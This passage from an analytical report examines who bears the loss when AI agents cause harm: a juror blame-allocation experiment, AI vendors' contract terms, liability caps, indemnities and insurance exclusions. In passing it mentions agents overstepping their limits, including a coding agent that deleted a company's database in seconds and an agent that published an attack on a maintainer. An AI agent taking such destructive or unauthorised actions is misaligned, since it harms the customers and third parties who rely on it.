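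Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and supplied it. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69, or 36 per cent, had blamed the AI at least once. They did so more often when the AI had clearly contributed to the harm, blaming it in 37 per cent of answers about the deleted records but in fewer than 10 per cent of those about the diet.

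In their first answers about the novel, three participants divided the fault identically: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were quite different.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation under comparative fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
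| The company's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. When the researchers removed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of these answers (73 per cent). The user alone received it in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. This count assumes the company should have received the whole share, so it includes people who only scaled up their earlier figures in proportion. The victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would have given them in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that people redirected the blame, but the 73 per cent figure matters more to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee.

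Some of these shifts may be second thoughts. The experiment can't rule that out, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Participants read one-paragraph stories, with notes on who could have prevented the harm, and decided alone. A real jury hears witnesses and lawyers and has to reach a verdict together, which might correct such shifts or make them larger. The experiment also can't show how jurors would divide fault between a model developer and a separate provider, because one company was both in every scenario.

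Shifting fault to the user doesn't hurt victims if the user can pay. If he can't, victims lose as much under several liability as they would if the fault had been shifted to them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a company with any share of the fault would have to cover the user's share. The same rule could also make a careless user with savings pay a bankrupt start-up's share.

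One objection is that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company if they knew this would get the victim paid in full. In a third phase, the researchers taught some participants joint and several liability or another rule with a threshold, and showed them what each percentage of fault would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without a threshold. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save his claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

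Joint and several liability would not help victims who are themselves assigned the AI's share of the fault. After the researchers removed the AI from the server scenario, participants assigned an average of 41 per cent of the fault to the neighbour who had lost his records. He would then recover about $59,000 of his $100,000 under comparative fault, and nothing in a state such as Maryland, which still bars claimants who are even slightly to blame.

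## What vendors' terms and insurance do with the risk

Even if a court puts most of the fault on an agent's provider, the customer may recover very little. Most customers have accepted standard terms that make them responsible for what the agent does and limit what the provider owes them. These terms mostly move risk to the customer, although Pillsbury argued that broad discretion should move it to the provider.

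### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, make both consumers and businesses responsible for whatever the company's autonomous agents, called "dots", do, share or buy on their behalf. Customers decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give a dot. They must supervise it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing its actions and messages. If a dot makes a mistaken purchase, the customer has to take this up with the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas' *Apps Used At Own Risk*, part of an online archive of companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026.

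This section deals with discretion directly, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Pillsbury. A customer who gives an agent more authority takes on a heavier duty to supervise it, because more can go wrong. If Heyneman had used a dot to get into Davos, OpenAI could have replied that he chose to let the dot negotiate while he slept and that he reviewed none of its messages.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning steps that Claude takes on the user's behalf. Users accept that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should not rely on them without checking independently. That advice suits answers better than actions, because a user can check a legal citation before filing it, but checking after an agent has cancelled a booking may be too late to save it.

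Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and leave them to decide when a person should review the output.

In April 2026, the Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It found that none of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty or care to the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. All four supply their services "as is", meaning they do not promise the services will work correctly.

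OpenAI promised businesses slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which warranted that its services would materially match their documentation. That helps if a documented approval feature fails, but not if the agent works as described and chooses a foolish step. Loyal Agents reports that the current version states that OpenAI and its customer are not each other's agents. *Agents Aren't Agents* proposed treating the provider as the customer's legal agent. The new clause makes that harder, although a court can disregard the label.

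| Terms | Date | Who answers for the agent's acts | The most the provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | The user | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, business | 1 January 2026 | The customer | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, consumer (US) | 8 October 2025 | The user | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | The customer | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
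| Google, consumer | 22 May 2024 | The user | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| xAI, consumer | 10 April 2026 | The user | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater |

### Who indemnifies whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify business customers against claims that their services or output infringe somebody's intellectual property. Neither company's standard indemnity covers an agent that deletes a client's data, defames a stranger or discriminates against a job applicant.

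Even the intellectual property indemnity may not apply when an agent is involved. Agents are useful largely because they work inside other companies' software, but OpenAI excludes output that a customer uses in combination with other companies' products, and Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other technology. OpenAI also excludes cases in which the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature.

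Customers also indemnify vendors, sometimes more broadly than vendors indemnify them. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, customers had to cover claims against OpenAI that related to their applications or content, and the liability cap did not apply. ConductAtlas records the same exception to the cap in the current version. If a business builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the agent publishes an attack on somebody, and the victim sues OpenAI, the business might have to reimburse OpenAI without limit, while its own claim against OpenAI could not exceed a year's fees.

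Anthropic requires businesses to cover claims about the data they provide or about prohibited uses. Its terms for American consumers are broader and require them to cover any loss to Anthropic arising from their use of the service or from the service's actions. OpenAI's consumer terms, the *Terms of Use* (2026), require an indemnity only from businesses and other organisations. If Company Y in the Singapore hypothetical had used Anthropic's consumer wording, and the victims of the data leak had won damages from Y, Y could have demanded the money from Alice, even though she had told the assistant to consult her first. She probably could not have paid, and a court might have refused to make her.

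### How a cap and an exclusion work together

Most of these contracts limit the provider's liability in two ways. An exclusion bars the customer from recovering some kinds of loss, usually "consequential" or "indirect" losses, and a cap limits the total the customer can recover for the rest.

Suppose a company pays $12,000 a year for an agent, under a contract that excludes lost profit and caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees. The provider breaks the contract, and the agent causes a $300,000 loss. If none of the loss is excluded, the provider owes at most $12,000 and the customer bears at least $288,000. If only $5,000 counts as direct loss, for restoring some files, and the remaining $295,000 is excluded as lost profit, the provider owes $5,000, which is already below the cap.

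| Terms | Provider pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and a $12,000 cap | $5,000 | $295,000 |
| Exclusion and a $120,000 cap | $5,000 | $295,000 |
| No exclusion and a $12,000 cap | $12,000 | $288,000 |
| No exclusion and a $120,000 cap | $120,000 | $180,000 |

A customer that negotiates a cap ten times higher but leaves the exclusion alone therefore gains nothing in this example.

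The cap can also be lower for a new customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both base it on what the business has paid over the previous twelve months. A customer billed $1,000 a month could recover only $3,000 for a loss suffered after three months. For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excluded liability entirely. A consumer who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic's American consumer terms exclude even direct losses, so its cap would matter only if a court refused to apply that exclusion.

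#### Which losses the exclusion removes

In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The English court refused to award the mill's lost profits because they would not ordinarily follow from such a delay and the carrier had not known that the mill would stop. Lawyers usually call losses that arise naturally from a breach "direct" and those that depend on special circumstances "indirect" or "consequential".

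According to Clifford Chance, technology contracts typically exclude several losses that a faulty agent is likely to cause, including profits lost on a mispriced product, fines for an automated compliance failure, revenue lost during a disruption, customers lost after a public mistake, and deleted databases. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* adds examples from manufacturing. An agent might place excess orders because it misread duplicated data, or cut safety stock so far that a production line stops.

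Some of these losses may be easier to recover than the lists suggest. In another of Foley & Lardner's examples, a logistics agent mistakes a data lag for a late shipment and pays for unneeded air freight. If the provider broke its contract by supplying that agent, the customer could argue that the freight bill is a direct loss, since overspending on freight is an ordinary result of a faulty freight agent. Losses from deleted data are harder to recover because Anthropic's business terms include data among the excluded losses. But the terms list data as an example of consequential loss, so a customer might argue that the cost of restoring it is a direct loss and still recoverable.

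Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* points out that the cap and the exclusion matter only if the provider has broken the contract. A provider that promised only good industry practice might keep that promise by testing for errors, releasing the agent in stages, logging incidents and documenting known limitations. If the provider does this and the agent still loses $300,000, the customer bears the whole loss.

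### Limits on what the terms can do

Third parties have not accepted these terms and can still sue the provider, although an indemnity may require the customer to reimburse the provider. The law also limits how much liability a contract between the provider and the customer can exclude.

California law governs the American terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. The state's Civil Code prevents a company from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also applies to clauses that only limit the damages for wilful injury. The court left companies free to limit their liability for an ordinary breach of contract, the claim most customers of a faulty agent would have to bring.

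OpenAI's liability cap for business customers has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer relying on that exception would need evidence about people at OpenAI, since software cannot be negligent or act wilfully. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* quotes Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, who expects lawsuits to focus on what a provider knew about its system's limitations and when. A provider that knew its agent sometimes deleted databases and hid this from customers would get much less protection from its terms than one that did not know.

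#### Consumer law

Anthropic's British and American consumer terms took effect on the same day, but they give users different rights. In the British version, Anthropic accepts that it cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It also accepts that paying subscribers keep their legal right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The British terms still make users responsible for all of Claude's actions.

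Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a court can refuse to enforce a term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. It could well reject one that made Alice pay for a hack she had tried to prevent. British businesses have weaker protection under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Limits on liability in a supplier's standard terms generally have to be reasonable, and a court considering a cap looks at the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself.

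#### Clauses that would empty the supplier's promise

English courts are reluctant to read an exclusion so broadly that the supplier has promised nothing. Bristows notes that judges have said this would reduce a core obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". If a provider agreed to run a company's payroll but disclaimed responsibility for paying people correctly, a court would look for a narrower reading of the disclaimer.

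*Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a case about a human agent, shows how far this protection goes between businesses. A factory owner paid Securicor, a security firm, less than £9 a week for night patrols, and a guard started a fire that burned the factory down. The contract excluded liability for such an act unless Securicor could have foreseen and prevented it by taking due care. The House of Lords enforced the exclusion, noting that the fee was modest and that both companies could judge the risk and insure against it.

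The case is a very favourable precedent for AI providers, although the contract predated the 1977 Act. The guard did something nobody had asked him to do, on a job that paid his employer very little, and the customer bore the loss. The judges enforced the exclusion because it was clear, and it still left Securicor with a duty to take care in choosing and supervising its guards. Similarly, a provider that disclaims its agent's mistakes but accepts responsibility for testing still owes the customer a meaningful obligation.

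#### Human oversight when nobody is watching

Bristows thinks terms requiring the customer to supervise the agent and not to rely on its output still work for agents that regularly hand control back to a person. But it is unsure how courts would apply them to agents that act without such checkpoints. Khater similarly told Barry that providers designed these disclaimers for software whose operator controls the output.

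The point is persuasive, but it depends on why nobody was watching. If the product offered an approval step and the customer turned it off, the provider can fairly rely on the oversight clause. Its case is much weaker if the agent can finish before anyone could react, as when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and weaker still if the provider advertised the agent as something customers can leave alone. A court might then read "oversight" as a duty to set sensible limits beforehand. OpenAI's clause on dots partly fits this reading, because it lists limits as well as review.

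Even if a court ignores the oversight clause, the customer might not get any money. The provider loses one defence, but the customer still has to show that the provider broke a promise, and the liability cap still applies. Bristows' argument is therefore strongest when the provider has promised an outcome and uses the oversight clause to escape that promise. It helps much less if the customer bought access to software "as is".

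### The providers' case for these terms

Anthropic justifies these limitations in its consumer terms by saying that it would not offer the service without them. In the earlier invented example, $20 of expected harm remained each time a company set only the outcome, even after the provider had installed its safeguard. A provider that accepted this loss on a $20 monthly subscription would have spent the month's revenue after one run.

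Providers also can't price a risk they know little about, and when they charge a flat fee, they seldom learn how much each customer could lose. The customer chooses the agent's permissions and can reduce the possible loss much more cheaply than the provider can by investigating every account. Clifford Chance, which advises customers to seek better protection, acknowledges a trade-off between a solution's price and how much liability the supplier accepts. Jason Barnwell, the chief legal officer of the software company Agiloft, told Barry that businesses have accepted the same basic structure from ordinary software vendors for decades.

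The argument that vendors know too little about their customers' use to price the risk is weaker than it used to be, at least for the most closely watched models. Anthropic's service-specific terms allow it to keep and review data on customers' use of models it designates "Covered Models", even if it had promised some of those customers not to retain their data. A company that reviews inputs and outputs for safety can see some of what its customers' agents do. It may still not know what a deleted file was worth, or have staff who could judge each task, but it could begin to vary its prices with the risk.

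Low prices also don't justify giving a large business customer the same allocation. If a bank offers to pay ten times the standard fee for a higher liability cap, the provider can no longer object that its price is based on low liability. Barry reports that large financial institutions have enough buying power to demand better terms, but that most are not using it.

### Providers that accept more risk

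Providers most clearly accept wider liability in areas they understand well. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave their intellectual property indemnities uncapped. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also let customers recover consequential losses, up to the overall liability cap, if it breached its security or confidentiality obligations. In each case the provider controls most of the risk, through its choice of training data or its own security.

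Writing about the PocketOS deletion in *Agentic AI contracts*, the law firm Lander & Rogers expects liability for agents to develop in the same way. It thinks a vendor is unlikely to accept blanket liability for how an agent carries out its functions, but may accept liability for failing to monitor, test and recalibrate the agent or to keep recent backups. Such a promise would cover losses caused by the vendor's neglect, and the customer would bear the rest.

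Customers have more leverage over small developers that build agents on other companies' models, so they may get more protection from them. But Lander & Rogers warns that a small developer can rarely pass its obligations up to the model's owner. If it promises a customer $300,000 of protection and can recover only a year's fees from the model's owner, it has to cover the difference itself. The customer may therefore recover only what the developer's own funds or insurance can cover.

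Other providers charge only for successful outcomes, which puts their fees at risk but nothing else. Intercom, for example, has charged 99 cents for each customer query that its Fin agent resolves and nothing for those it doesn't. Loyal Agents suggests that companies selling agents could accept defined duties of loyalty or care in their contracts, even if the developer of the underlying model does not.

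### Insurance

#### Exclusions from ordinary policies

A company that cannot recover its losses from its provider may claim on its own insurance, but some insurers have begun to exclude losses involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

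These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which would not have paid for most of the known agent losses anyway. Such policies cover injury and damage to tangible property, and the standard American policy does not count electronic data as tangible property. It would not have covered PocketOS's database or Heyneman's sponsorship fee. But a business whose agent published something like the attack on the software maintainer might have had cover for a defamation claim, and would lose it under either exclusion form.

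The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional errors. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Professional policies often cover clients' financial losses, so this exclusion could matter more than Verisk's to an accountancy firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier on a client's behalf.

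The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. Simultaneous losses are a particular danger when thousands of businesses use agents built on the same model.

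#### Policies for AI failures

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure, which backs a provider's guarantee of its product's performance. A provider might guarantee a maximum error rate, and Munich Re would cover what the provider owes customers if the product exceeds that rate. This lets a small company make a guarantee that it could not afford alone.

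In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI. According to the Financial Times, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. The insurer therefore has to assess the system beforehand to establish its expected performance. Basing payment on a drop in accuracy suits a gradual decline better than a single disastrous mistake. An agent that normally fails in 5 per cent of its tasks could delete a live database without its failure rate changing.

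The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links its insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard requires safeguards that stop an agent from using its tools for unauthorised actions, and outside testing of those safeguards. This comes closer to pricing discretion, but the standard mainly restricts permissions. An insurer has good reason to prefer that, because a $1,000 spending limit caps what it might have to pay for a bad purchase, while an instruction to spend sensibly leaves the amount to the agent.

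Insurers generally price such cover case by case. An underwriter may well charge more for an agent that chooses its own steps, but without published rates, customers can't look up how much they would save by adding an approval step or narrowing the task.

Khater expects insurers to change providers' terms faster than regulators will. He predicts that underwriters will ask businesses to show that their AI suppliers share the risk, and that customers of providers that refuse will not be able to get adequate cover. That would give providers a commercial reason to raise their liability caps. But it depends on insurers wanting to cover AI risks, because an insurer that excludes such risks from its policies has no need to ask what the provider agreed to pay.
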